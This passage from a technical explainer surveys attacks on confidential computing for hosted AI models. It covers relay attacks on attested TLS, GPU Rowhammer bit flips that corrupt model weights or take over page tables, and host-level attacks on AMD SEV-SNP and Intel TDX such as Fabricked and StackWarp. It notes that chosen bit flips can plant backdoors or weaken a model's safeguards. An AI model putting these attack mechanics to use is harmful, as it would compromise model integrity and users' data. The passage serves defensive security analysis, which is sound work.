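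The attacker can now read the conversation and reply with anything, including the output of a different model. The user is no longer talking to the approved model, even though it may still be running unmodified on the genuine server.

The researchers modelled seven ways of tying a report to a connection. Four used a single value: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or an *early exporter*, which TLS derives before the two sides have agreed on a shared secret. The other three combined these values. None of the seven stopped relay attacks. The model already included a fix for diversion, so relay attacks exploit a separate weakness. News coverage such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* treats the two as one.

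All seven lack a secret that belongs to one particular connection. In TLS, the client and server each choose a private number and send the other a value calculated from it, which lets both work out the same secret. Suppose, using unrealistically small numbers, that each raises 5 to the power of its private number and sends the remainder after dividing by 23. The client chooses 6 and sends 8, and the server chooses 15 and sends 19. An attacker between them chooses 4 and sends each of them the result, which is also 4.

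The client's secret is then 4⁶, which leaves a remainder of 2, and the server's is 4¹⁵, which leaves 3. If the server includes a value derived from its secret in the report, the client can compare it with the value derived from its own secret, find that the two differ, and end the connection. The stolen handshake key does not help the attacker, who has no practical way to make the secrets match when the numbers are of realistic size.

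### Affected products and the dispute over severity

In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Sardar named four systems affected by the relay attack: Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and had not found the attack.

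The flaw in Cocos AI is publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-33697. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, it has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware, and had no patch when the entry appeared in March 2026. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a *transient execution attack*, which exploits work that a processor does in advance and then discards.

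People disagree about how much that condition reduces the risk. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, if the TEE is otherwise secure, stealing the key requires a physical attack, so diversion is dangerous only when it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. It proposes having an organisation vouch that a particular machine belongs to it. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the flaw but attributes it to one method of binding reports to connections, not to the hardware's root of trust. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the formal results support this distinction.

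Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that keys can leak without physical access. Software inside the virtual machine normally generates the TLS key, and the hardware report does not show whether it used good random numbers. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poorly random values while signalling success. They do not show that this exposed a key in any attested TLS product, so the route is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated. Even so, it is clearly better for a protocol to survive the loss of one key, and the change required is modest.

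Several suppliers have made changes. Privasys, another affected company, moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable that month. A later catalogue entry, reproduced in OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026), lists only versions of Contrast before 1.16.0 as affected, which implies that version 1.16.0 contains a fix.

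Cocos AI's experience also shows that redesigning a protocol does not rule out errors in the software that implements it. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic announced a redesign that ties the report to the handshake's traffic keys. In August 2026, however, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each scored 9.1. According to one, its software for AMD servers could accept a report in which the field meant to identify the session was empty or missing. A proof about the protocol would not reveal this error, because it assumes that the software checks this field.

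### The standards response

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on attested TLS called SEAT. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires a link between the attestation report and the TLS connection, fresh evidence for each connection, and formal analysis while the standard is being written. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter.

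The IETF's SEAT group had not excluded any design at its November 2025 meeting, according to the minutes. The prototype's maintainers archived it in July 2026, and one vulnerable proposal was withdrawn a day later. Another proposal keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a check afterwards. Sardar and colleagues concede that the later check may prevent relay attacks, but argue that it makes attestation during the handshake unnecessary. Operators who want to repeat attestation during a long connection need a method that works after the handshake anyway.

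The charter also forbids changes to existing TLS messages. This appears to exclude the repair that Sardar's team first suggested, which altered one of those messages, but it still allows a report sent after the handshake and tied to the connection's secret. The group had not finished a standard by July 2026, when *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) was still a draft of the requirements.

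*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which adds an attestation check specific to each connection without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates. TLSLatch keeps the ordinary identity check, so a client can verify both whose server it has reached and what the server is running. The researchers tested it on a confidential virtual machine with a processor from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon.

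### Attesting to a model's properties

An attestation report normally identifies software by its hash, which does not show how a model behaves. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose adding information about behaviour by running an auditor's benchmark and a developer's model together inside a TEE. The hardware signs evidence linking the result to that benchmark and model. This setup hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. The researchers' prototype ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

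Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model scores 92% on a test of medical safety. The signed result would contain the score and digests of the weights and the test. When a user later connects to the service, its attestation report can include a digest of the weights it loaded. If this matches the weights digest in the signed result, the user knows that the service is running the model that was tested, without having to trust the developer's published score.

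This proves only that a particular program produced a particular score from particular weights. The test may still measure safety poorly, or the model may have a backdoor that the questions never trigger. The score also applies only to the configuration used in the audit. If the auditor tested the model with "Never recommend a dose of medication" in its system prompt, both the signed result and the report from the live service must include the prompt's digest. Otherwise the administrator could delete "Never" and the service would still display a valid score of 92%.

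## Experiments on weights altered after they were checked

A server that includes a digest of its weights in an attestation report normally computes the digest once, while loading the model. Encrypted transfers should protect the weights from undetected changes on their way to a protected GPU. But the weights then stay in GPU memory for days or weeks, and neither the report nor a signature on the model file reveals a change made there.

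Page-ownership tables and firewalls block unauthorised reads and writes. Since 2025, researchers have shown that a program can change data in a graphics card's memory without writing to it.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If *s* is the sign bit, and *E* and *F* are the exponent and fraction read as whole numbers, an ordinary weight has the value

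(−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + *F*/128).

For a weight of 0.5, *s* and *F* are 0 and *E* is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the original weight only to about 0.504.

Trained weights nearly always fall between −2 and 2, and every weight in that range has a zero in the top exponent position. Changing that zero to a one can make the weight far larger. The GPU multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so one very large product swamps all the others. A model with 70 billion parameters has 1.12 trillion bits of weights, and changing one of them may be enough to ruin the model.

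The older FP16 format has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still far outside the normal range for a weight.

### Flipping bits by reading the row next door

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row over and over, cells in nearby rows leak faster, and some flip before their next refresh. This is called *Rowhammer*. Access controls don't block it because the attacker reads only memory they are allowed to read.

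Researchers had known about Rowhammer in CPU memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. The team used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, and left its error correction off. The card's memory refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but it can track only 16 rows in each bank, or section, of a chip. The team overloaded this defence by hammering up to 24 rows at once, in time with the refreshes.

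After 30 hours on each of four banks, they found eight cells that flipped. The same method produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

They then used four of these faulty cells against five image-recognition models stored in FP16. For each combination of cell and model they made 50 attempts, shifting the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit. With either one, average accuracy fell from 71% to under 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits and never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

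Reporting the worst of 50 attempts overstates how reliable a single attempt would be. But eight attempts with one of the damaging cells were enough to destroy nearly all of the models' accuracy, so luck played only a small part.

These were real memory faults, and the attacker did not need to know anything about the weights. However, the attacker had to run their own programs on the victim's card, and the victim had to use a memory manager that immediately reassigns freed memory to the next program. This let the attacker release a block with a known faulty cell just before the model loaded into it. The result was also crude, because an operator would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong.

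### From random damage to control of the GPU

In 2026, several teams attacked the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. A flipped bit in a page-table entry makes one of the attacker's addresses point to the wrong physical page. If that page holds another page table, the attacker can edit it and reach the rest of the GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes using this method to read and write arbitrary GPU memory and to alter program code without detection. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can also degrade a model's accuracy.

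This matters more for integrity than the original attack, because someone who can write anywhere in GPU memory can choose the new weights. If they knew enough about the model, they could make a careful edit that leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

Some of these attacks extend from the GPU into the CPU's memory. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the IOMMU is off. This hardware unit limits which parts of CPU memory a device can reach. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting buffers that the GPU is allowed to use and then exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver. Slides for *GeForge* also report bit flips on the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

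The early attacks found few usable cells. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUThor* that these attacks spent as much time on decoy rows, which divert the chip's defence, as on the row doing the damage. Hammering that row harder had failed because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row. The researchers avoided this by spreading the requests over different groups of threads and different parts of the row, which let them hammer it 6.6 times as intensively. Their comparison with the early attacks was made with error correction off and takes the earlier counts from each team's own paper.

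| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Target in the demonstration | Reaches the CPU with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Model weights | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 18 | Page tables | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Page tables | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Page tables | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Page tables | Yes |

GPUThor produced bit flips on all four Ampere-generation workstation cards in its main tests, with up to 377,000 per GB on the A5000. Finding a usable cell and taking over the page tables took about a minute on each card. With GPUHammer's method, the same job took almost 22 hours on the A6000. GPUThor produced no flips on the newer Ada-generation cards tested, or on an A30, which has a different type of memory.

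The cards that showed bit flips all predate GPU confidential computing, and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor tested an H100 or a Blackwell card. Confidential computing should also keep a hostile tenant off the GPU, because it gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine. Lin and colleagues argue this in the GPUHammer paper but did not test it. An attacker would then have to start inside the virtual machine, for example from a low-privilege program that shares the GPU with the model. The GPUThor attack started from such a program when it took over an unprotected machine, so this route is worth testing on protected hardware.

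### When the attacker chooses the bits

Other studies estimate how much damage an attacker could do by choosing exactly which bits to flip. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) simulated such faults and found that one well-placed flip reduced accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. Simulation measures how fragile the model is, but assumes that the memory has a faulty cell where the attacker needs one.

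Chosen bit flips can also change a model's behaviour without wrecking the model. Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Lin and colleagues, report that one flip is enough to plant a backdoor in a neural network. Coalson and colleagues (2025) report that 25 or fewer flips can weaken a language model's safeguards.

An attacker who wants to flip particular bits normally needs a copy of the weights, which is easy to get for an openly released model and hard for a proprietary one. They also need to know where each weight sits in memory. Even at GPUThor's rate, only about one bit in 70,000 on the A6000 can flip, and it may flip in only one direction. To hit 25 specific bits by hammering alone, an attacker would have to move the model's data around until each bit landed on a suitable cell. An attacker who takes over the page tables avoids all this and can simply write the 25 changes, which makes the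 studies of chosen flips more worrying than they were in 2025.

### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory as the main defence against Rowhammer. This memory stores extra check bits with the data, one byte for every 16 on the A6000. The hardware can correct one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a fourth bit, in which case the hardware flips that bit too and continues with corrupted data.

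All eight of the original GPUHammer flips were single-bit errors, so error correction would have repaired them. Turning it on slowed machine-learning workloads on the A6000 by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. But GPUThor's researchers rented three of their cards from a cloud provider that left error correction off and gave them no way to enable it.

Lin and colleagues hammered four memory banks on their own A6000 with error correction on. This caused 94 double errors, which the card detected but could not repair, and one triple error, which it did not detect. With error correction off, four banks on the same card had shown more than 57,000 bit flips. Error correction therefore stopped almost all the flips, but the one undetected error was still enough to take over the host.

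The attacker could also exploit some of the detected errors. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after a double error, and in 26 of the 94 cases that was long enough to use the corrupted page table. With the IOMMU off, this also gave the attacker control of the host. Preparing the attack took about four days, and carrying it out took less than two minutes.

The card counts the errors it corrects, so an administrator who watches for a sudden rise could catch the four-day hammering attack early, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. But error correction was designed to fix accidental errors, and it doesn't detect changes made by an attacker with ordinary write access, because the hardware computes new check bits for whatever they write.

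### Encryption and integrity trees

Encrypting the weights in memory makes it harder for an attacker to choose the result of a bit flip, but may increase the damage. With Intel's CPU memory encryption, flipping one bit of ciphertext turns eight bfloat16 weights into random values. Each has a one in four chance that its top two exponent bits are set, giving it a magnitude above 10¹⁹. The chance that at least one of the eight is that large is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Intel's optional 28-bit tag would catch nearly all such changes.

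Other kinds of encryption leave the attacker in full control. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a decryption unit for small devices whose CPU and AI accelerator share memory. The unit decrypts weights in 64-byte pieces as they enter the accelerator, so the shared memory holds only ciphertext. It XORs the data with a secret stream of bits, the *keystream*. XOR gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.

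The first four bits of 0.5 in bfloat16 are 0011. If the keystream is 1010, the memory holds the XOR of the two, 1001. An attacker who flips the second bit changes this to 1101, which decrypts to 0111. The second bit is the top exponent bit, so the weight changes from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the weight.

Naskar acknowledges this and calls it the most important gap to close before the design is ready for production. He describes the attacker as someone with physical access to the memory, but software access might be enough. On an existing Jetson device without the unit, he used administrator rights to read every weight of three models from shared memory, and an administrator who can map that memory for reading can probably also write to it.

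He suggests fixing this with an authentication code for every 64-byte piece. ResNet-18, at 46.8 MB, has about 731,000 pieces, and their 16-byte codes would take up 11.7 MB, more than the 4 MB of memory inside the accelerator. The codes would therefore have to go in the shared memory, where an attacker could replace both a piece and its code with an older pair.

An *integrity tree* prevents this. The device reduces the codes to one root hash, as a transparency log does with its entries, and keeps that root inside the chip. For ResNet-18, the tree has 20 levels. Changing a piece or restoring an old one changes the hashes on its path to the root, so the device would stop before using the altered weight. Checking up to 20 hashes for each piece could be slow unless the chip keeps the upper levels in its own memory. Naskar leaves the design and timing to future work, so his estimate that decryption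 takes only 1.6% of memory bandwidth excludes any integrity check. The estimate also comes from a model of the hardware, because nobody has built the chip.

### Hashing the weights again while the model runs

A server can also repeat the check. Spoczynski and Melara propose a framework that hashes the weights on the GPU. An ordinary hash is poorly suited to a GPU because it processes a file from start to finish, so the framework divides the model into chunks, hashes many at once and combines the results in a tree. After an update, it needs to rehash only the chunks that changed.

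They say that this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, which is plausible as an estimate from the hardware's speed. By their numbers, the connection from the CPU carries 32 GB per second, so delivering the model takes at least three seconds. Once the model is in GPU memory, a fast GPU can read 3 TB per second, so one pass over the weights would take at least 0.03 seconds. Hashing would add to the total.

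One of their examples repeats the check every 30 seconds, which would use about 0.1% of the GPU's time at the theoretical limit. A Rowhammer flip stays in place until something overwrites it, so the next check would find it, and the damaged model would have answered users for half a minute at most. An attacker with full write access is harder to catch, because they could restore the correct weights just before each check or use their control of the page tables to show the checking program a clean copy.

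The gap between check and use can reappear in the checking software. In the sample code that Spoczynski and Melara give for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, the loader reads the model file, hashes it on the GPU, and then reads the file from disk again to load the model. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads gets an unchecked model loaded. The fix is to hash the copy in GPU memory that the model will use.

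The checking program needs protection as well. Spoczynski and Melara expect this protection to come from TDX Connect, Intel's extension for bringing devices such as GPUs into a confidential virtual machine. A confidential virtual machine with an H100 could already run a similar check in principle, since the GPU's firewall blocks the host from accessing both the weights and the program that hashes them. An intruder inside the virtual machine could still switch the check off.

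## Experiments with attacks by the host's own software

Confidential virtual machines are designed to keep out the host's own software, but since 2024 researchers have found several ways for that software to get in on both AMD and Intel servers.

### An ownership table that never reached memory

When an AMD server turns on SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor writes the first entries of the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe how a malicious host can stop those entries from reaching memory.

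AMD builds its server processors from several small chips joined by an interconnect called the Infinity Fabric. The fabric's settings determine whether a request goes to the memory modules or to a device such as a network card. The motherboard's boot firmware chooses the settings for devices and is then supposed to have the Secure Processor lock them. SEV-SNP treats this firmware as untrusted, so the Secure Processor should have checked that the settings were locked, but it did not.

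That mistake was serious because the fabric applied the device settings first to the Secure Processor's own requests, even those meant for memory. A hostile host could therefore send the Secure Processor's writes to an address with no device, and the fabric would discard them. SEV-SNP appeared to start normally, but the table kept whatever the hypervisor had put there beforehand, including permission for the hypervisor to keep editing it.

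With control of the table, the researchers could turn on a guest's debugging mode, in which the Secure Processor decrypts or encrypts the guest's memory at the host's request. The attestation report shows whether this mode is on, so they let the guest start with it off and changed the setting afterwards. The setting is stored in an encrypted record, and overwriting the record without the key turns debugging on about half the time. Over 1,006 runs, the attack took an average of 1.59 milliseconds and 1.97 attempts, close to the expected two. The guest could not detect the failed attempts.

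The researchers also gave an altered virtual machine the launch measurement of an approved one, and succeeded in every attempt. In the dosing assistant example, an administrator could delete "Never" from the measured system prompt and still present the approved measurement. The signature would be genuine and the measurement would match the expected value, so the key broker would release the key to the weights.

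The team tested the attack on one Zen 5 server processor, the EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and did not try the attack on rented cloud machines for fear of damaging them. The attack requires altered boot firmware, which some motherboards block. Such a block could stop an intruder who had only taken over the hypervisor, but not a cloud company that designs its own boards.

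Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD on 3 August 2025 and proposed that the Secure Processor check or set the lock before starting SEV-SNP. The public disclosure followed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Shen and Qin report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) that AMD has issued firmware and microcode updates for this and related flaws.

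The ETH Zurich laboratory behind Fabricked had already broken SEV-SNP's start-up once, with RMPocalypse. A third attack, *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, also changed how the fabric routes requests and made the Secure Processor write values that the attacker controlled. After three attacks on the same small processor and its surroundings, there may well be others.

### Moving a protected machine's stack pointer

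The host can also corrupt a guest without touching its memory pages. A running program keeps temporary values on a *stack*, along with the addresses to return to after each function. The processor's stack pointer marks the program's current position in the stack. If the pointer is off by a few bytes, the program reads the wrong value or resumes in the wrong place.

SEV-SNP is meant to prevent the host from changing a guest's registers, including this one. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues at CISPA, a German security research centre, found that the host could change it.

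Simultaneous multithreading lets two threads run at once on one core of an AMD processor. The threads share a component that tracks pending changes to the stack pointer, and they also share an undocumented setting that turns this component off. When one thread changed the setting, the core did not coordinate the change properly with the other thread. A hypervisor on one thread could therefore shift the stack pointer of a guest on the other thread by a chosen amount, up to 640 bytes at a time. Encryption and the Reverse Map Table did not prevent this, because the hypervisor never read or wrote the guest's memory.

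| Target | What the attacker gained | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signing program | The private key | 49 of 100 |
| OpenSSH, a remote login service | A login without the password | 7 of 10 |
| sudo, which grants administrator rights | Full rights for an ordinary user | 16 of 20 |
| Linux kernel | Control of what the kernel runs | 10 of 10 |

Failed attempts did not crash the host or the virtual machine, so the attacker could keep trying. Each attempt on the signing program took less than a tenth of a second, and one usable fault was enough to recover the key.

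An RSA key contains two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and only their product *N* is public. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for each prime and then combine the results. If a fault spoils only the calculation for *p*, the correct signature *S* and the faulty signature *S′* still leave the same remainder when divided by *q*. Their difference is therefore a multiple of *q*, which the attacker can find as

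*q* = gcd(*S* − *S′*, *N*),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

For example, if *p* = 5 and *q* = 11, then *N* = 55. If the correct signature is 18 and the faulty one is 51, they differ by 33, and the largest number that divides both 33 and 55 is 11. Dividing 55 by 11 gives 5, so the attacker has both primes. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but a computer still finds the divisor almost at once.

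None of these experiments involved an AI model, but an attacker with administrator rights inside the guest could overwrite the weights, edit the system prompt or copy the model without changing the launch measurement. They could also read the TLS key needed for a relay attack without physical access to the server. Building the virtual machine without remote login or ordinary user accounts would remove two of the targets in the table but would not fix the underlying flaw.

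The researchers found the coordination bug on all eight processors they listed, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Only two of them, a Zen 2 and a Zen 4 server chip, support the protected guests that the full attack needs. The kernel attack ran on a laptop chip without that support, so its perfect score does not show how well it would work against confidential virtual machines. The same search on an Intel Xeon produced crashes but no comparable fault.

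Zhang and colleagues told AMD about the flaw on 24 March 2025 and kept it secret until 15 January 2026. AMD fixed it with a microcode update, which operators can load without restarting the server. According to CyberMaterial, patches for the affected server processors had been available since July 2025, and AMD rated the flaw as low severity. That rating is hard to justify, because the flaw gives the host administrator rights inside a virtual machine designed to keep the host out.

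An operator without the patch can switch multithreading off. SEV-SNP also has an option that keeps the second thread idle while a guest runs, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. The researchers could not test this option because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it.

CacheWarp (2024), an earlier attack from CISPA, exploited the fact that a processor holds recent writes in its cache before copying them to memory. Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues showed that the host could discard some of a guest's writes, which left the old values in place. Suppose a loading program changes a variable from 0 to 1 if the digest of the weights is wrong. If the host discards that write, the program reads 0 and loads the altered weights. AMD issued a microcode update for Zen 3 and fixed the problem in Zen 4, but StackWarp then worked on Zen 4.

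### Unauthorised microcode

SEV-SNP's trusted computing base includes *microcode*, the processor's updatable internal code. The processor is supposed to load only updates that AMD has signed. In 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw, which researchers call EntrySign, in how the processor checks these signatures.

Shen and Qin attribute the flaw to insecure cryptography in the update mechanism and say that it lets an attacker load any microcode. For a hosted model, this could be worse than StackWarp, because the attacker would not be limited to changing one register. AMD responded with new microcode and a higher version number, so that a remote verifier can reject processors without the fix.

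The host can also misuse information that it is allowed to send. Shen and Qin describe BadAML (2025), which exploited tables that describe the guest's hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs but the launch measurement does not cover. A malicious host could therefore inject code into an approved machine without changing its measurement. Two attacks from 2024, Heckler and WeSee, can change data inside the guest by sending it false interrupts and exploiting the way its kernel responds.

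### A setting that changed during migration

Cloud companies use *live migration* to move a running virtual machine to another server while they repair or update the first. An ordinary hypervisor copies the machine's memory, but a TDX hypervisor cannot read it. Instead, the TDX module encrypts the machine's state, and the module on the destination server checks and imports it. Version 1.5 of the module, which introduced live migration, has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, and every TDX customer has to trust the additional code.

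Google and Intel reviewed the new version together in 2025. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, report one flaw that let the host fully compromise a guest and four that leaked the module's memory. According to Google, quoted by SecurityWeek, the worst flaw let the host change a machine's settings after the module had checked them but before it had finished importing them. The host could then turn a migratable machine into a debuggable one and access its entire decrypted state.

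This is the same kind of mistake as checking weights in host memory and then copying them to an unprotected GPU. As in Fabricked, the customer could confirm that debugging was off, and the host could turn it on later. A host can start a migration at any time, so passing attestation at launch gave no protection.

Intel (2026) rates the flaw as high severity, with a score of 8.4 out of 10, and describes the attack as low in complexity. The flaw affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and several types of Xeon 6. Intel disclosed it on 10 February 2026, when corrected versions of the module were available. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers of its confidential virtual machines.

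The review was possible because Intel shares the module's source code. It did not cover side channels or MCHECK, the code that checks whether the boot firmware has configured an Intel server correctly. MCHECK does the job that AMD's Secure Processor failed to do in Fabricked, but even Google's reviewers could not get MCHECK's source code. Schlüter and colleagues had to abandon their analysis of Intel's defences for similar reasons. The lack of a published attack like Fabricked on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that Intel's check works.

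### Attacks that only read

StackWarp and Fabricked let the host change what a guest does. A side channel gives the host information about the guest but no way to alter it, so the model continues to answer as before. The host may still learn the weights, the users' inputs or a key.

With AMD's memory encryption, as with Intel's, anyone who can see the ciphertext can tell when a value repeats at the same address. Suppose a signing program stores each bit of its secret key in turn at one address. The host pauses the guest after each step and sees ciphertexts beginning 7C, E1, E1, 7C. The four bits must be 0110 or 1001. Each ciphertext always stands for the same bit, so there are only two possibilities for the whole key, however long it is, and the attacker can test both against the public key.

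Real programs don't handle keys this carelessly, but CipherLeaks (2021) exploited repeated ciphertext to attack *constant-time* code, whose timing is meant to reveal nothing about the key. Schlüter and colleagues cite two later attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used visible ciphertext to leak neural networks' weights and users' inputs.

A signing key of a few thousand bits is much easier to steal than a 140 GB model, and theft of the key is the greater threat to integrity.

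Recent AMD processors offer *ciphertext hiding*, which keeps the host from reading a guest's encrypted memory, as Intel TDX already did. Ciphertext hiding does not stop someone who probes the memory bus. AMD has also restricted what the host can learn from performance counters, which record events such as the number of instructions completed.

Zhang and colleagues list side-channel attacks through caches and other shared parts of the processor as unmitigated, and leave the defence to the guest's software. Swidowski and colleagues cite two attacks, TDXdown and TDXploit, that got around Intel TDX's protection against a host that pauses a guest after every instruction. Such pausing makes most side channels far more precise.

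### What a patch repairs

Vendors can reply that they have fixed most of these flaws, and they have a point. The dates show what the reply leaves out.

| Flaw | What the host could do to a hosted model | Reported or found | Form of the fix | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Alter or copy it | March 2025 | Microcode, from July 2025 | January 2026 |
| TDX migration flaw | Copy it, with a high risk to integrity according to Intel | April–September 2025 | New TDX module | February 2026 |
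| Fabricked | Alter or copy it, and forge its attestation report | August 2025 | Secure Processor firmware | April 2026 |

AMD had a patch for StackWarp about four months after the flaw was reported, and customers learned of the flaw about six months after that. Keeping a flaw secret until there is a patch normally protects users, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that in this case cloud companies must learn of it before their customers so that they can install the fix, even though a cloud company may be the attacker. Customers who fear only outside intruders can accept this, but it gives a provider that customers distrust several months' notice of the flaw.

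Customers also need proof that a server has been patched. The attestation report includes a *security version number* for each trusted component, which the manufacturer raises after an important fix. Swidowski and colleagues stress that customers must decide whether the reported environment is trustworthy enough. If a key broker still accepts the old number, an unpatched server can obtain the weights years after the fix. If the broker requires the new number too soon, servers still waiting for the update cannot obtain the key and the service stops.

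The firmware version number in a report is useful only if a compromised server cannot falsify it. Each of AMD's early SEV chips signed its reports with the same key, whatever firmware it ran. In 2019, Buhren and colleagues showed that an attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, extract this key and then forge reports with any version number.

SEV-SNP therefore derives a different key for each version. For a component with version number *v*, between 0 and 255, the chip hashes a secret root seed 255 − *v* times. Version 3 gets the seed after 252 hashes and version 4 after 251. Firmware with version 4 can compute version 3's value by hashing once more, but firmware with version 3 would have to reverse the hash to get version 4's. An attacker who takes over old firmware should thus be unable to pose as a patched server.

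This works only as long as the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted it using only software from EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They used a weakness that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the Secure Processor. The chip prevented this code from reading the seed but not from altering the permanent fuses that store it, which was enough to work out the seed.

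An attacker who has the seed can compute the signing key for any firmware version, including fully patched ones. They can then forge reports in that chip's name on any computer, so updating the original server does not help. One compromised chip is enough to deceive a verifier that accepts all genuine AMD processors.

Shen and Qin reported this last step, which they call BadFuse, in April 2026. AMD replied three weeks later that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on an earlier one that exploits a known flaw. The attack does depend on the earlier one, but the reply is unconvincing because AMD cannot change the flawed boot code in chips already sold, and the version-specific keys exist to contain an attacker who has taken over old firmware. Shen and Qin's proposed remedies include write protection for the fuses, which would require new hardware.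 Until such hardware is available, a cautious verifier could reject Milan processors or accept only individual chips whose history it knows.

Patches also do not protect secrets that have already leaked. If the host may have read a guest's memory, the developer needs to replace every key the guest held and tell verifiers to reject the old ones. Re-encrypting the model under a new key does not help if the attacker already has the weights.

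An altered model is easier to fix, because the operator can restart it from signed files on a patched server and check a fresh attestation report. But somebody has to suspect a problem first. Fabricked gives the guest no sign of an attack. Failed StackWarp attempts often crash a program inside the guest, so repeated unexplained crashes on an unpatched server would be worth investigating.

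## Experiments with physical access to the server

Firmware and microcode updates can repair many flaws but cannot change how a processor encrypts its memory. Since 2025, several teams have exploited weaknesses in that encryption with an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and observes or alters the traffic. An attacker must open the server to install it, and most of the attacks also require control of the host's software, which a cloud company's administrators already have.

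These attacks target the CPU's memory, since an H100's memory has no slot where an interposer would fit. They can still threaten a model, because the CPU side of the server holds the system prompt, the program that checks the weights and, on Intel machines, the keys that attestation reports depend on.

### Two weaknesses in memory encryption

Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Recent processors hide this ciphertext from the hypervisor, but a probe on the memory bus can still record it.

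The encryption also lacks *freshness*, the guarantee that data read from memory is the version last written. Suppose a 64-byte line of memory holds the instruction "Recommend a dose of medication on request", and the serving software tries to overwrite it with "Never recommend a dose of medication". If an attacker blocks that write, the old instruction stays in memory. It still decrypts correctly because the key and address are unchanged, so the model keeps recommending doses.

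*Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) points out that an authentication tag does not stop an attacker from restoring old data, because the attacker can restore the old tag too. The experiments below attacked keys and page tables rather than prompts, but they exploited the same two weaknesses.

### Why servers gave up freshness

Early versions of SGX did not have these weaknesses. *SecScale* (2024) explains that the processor kept a counter for each block of protected memory, increased it at every write and used its value in the encryption. The same data therefore produced different ciphertext each time it was written, and an old copy no longer matched the current counter. The counters were stored in ordinary memory, so SGX protected them with an integrity tree whose root stayed inside the processor.

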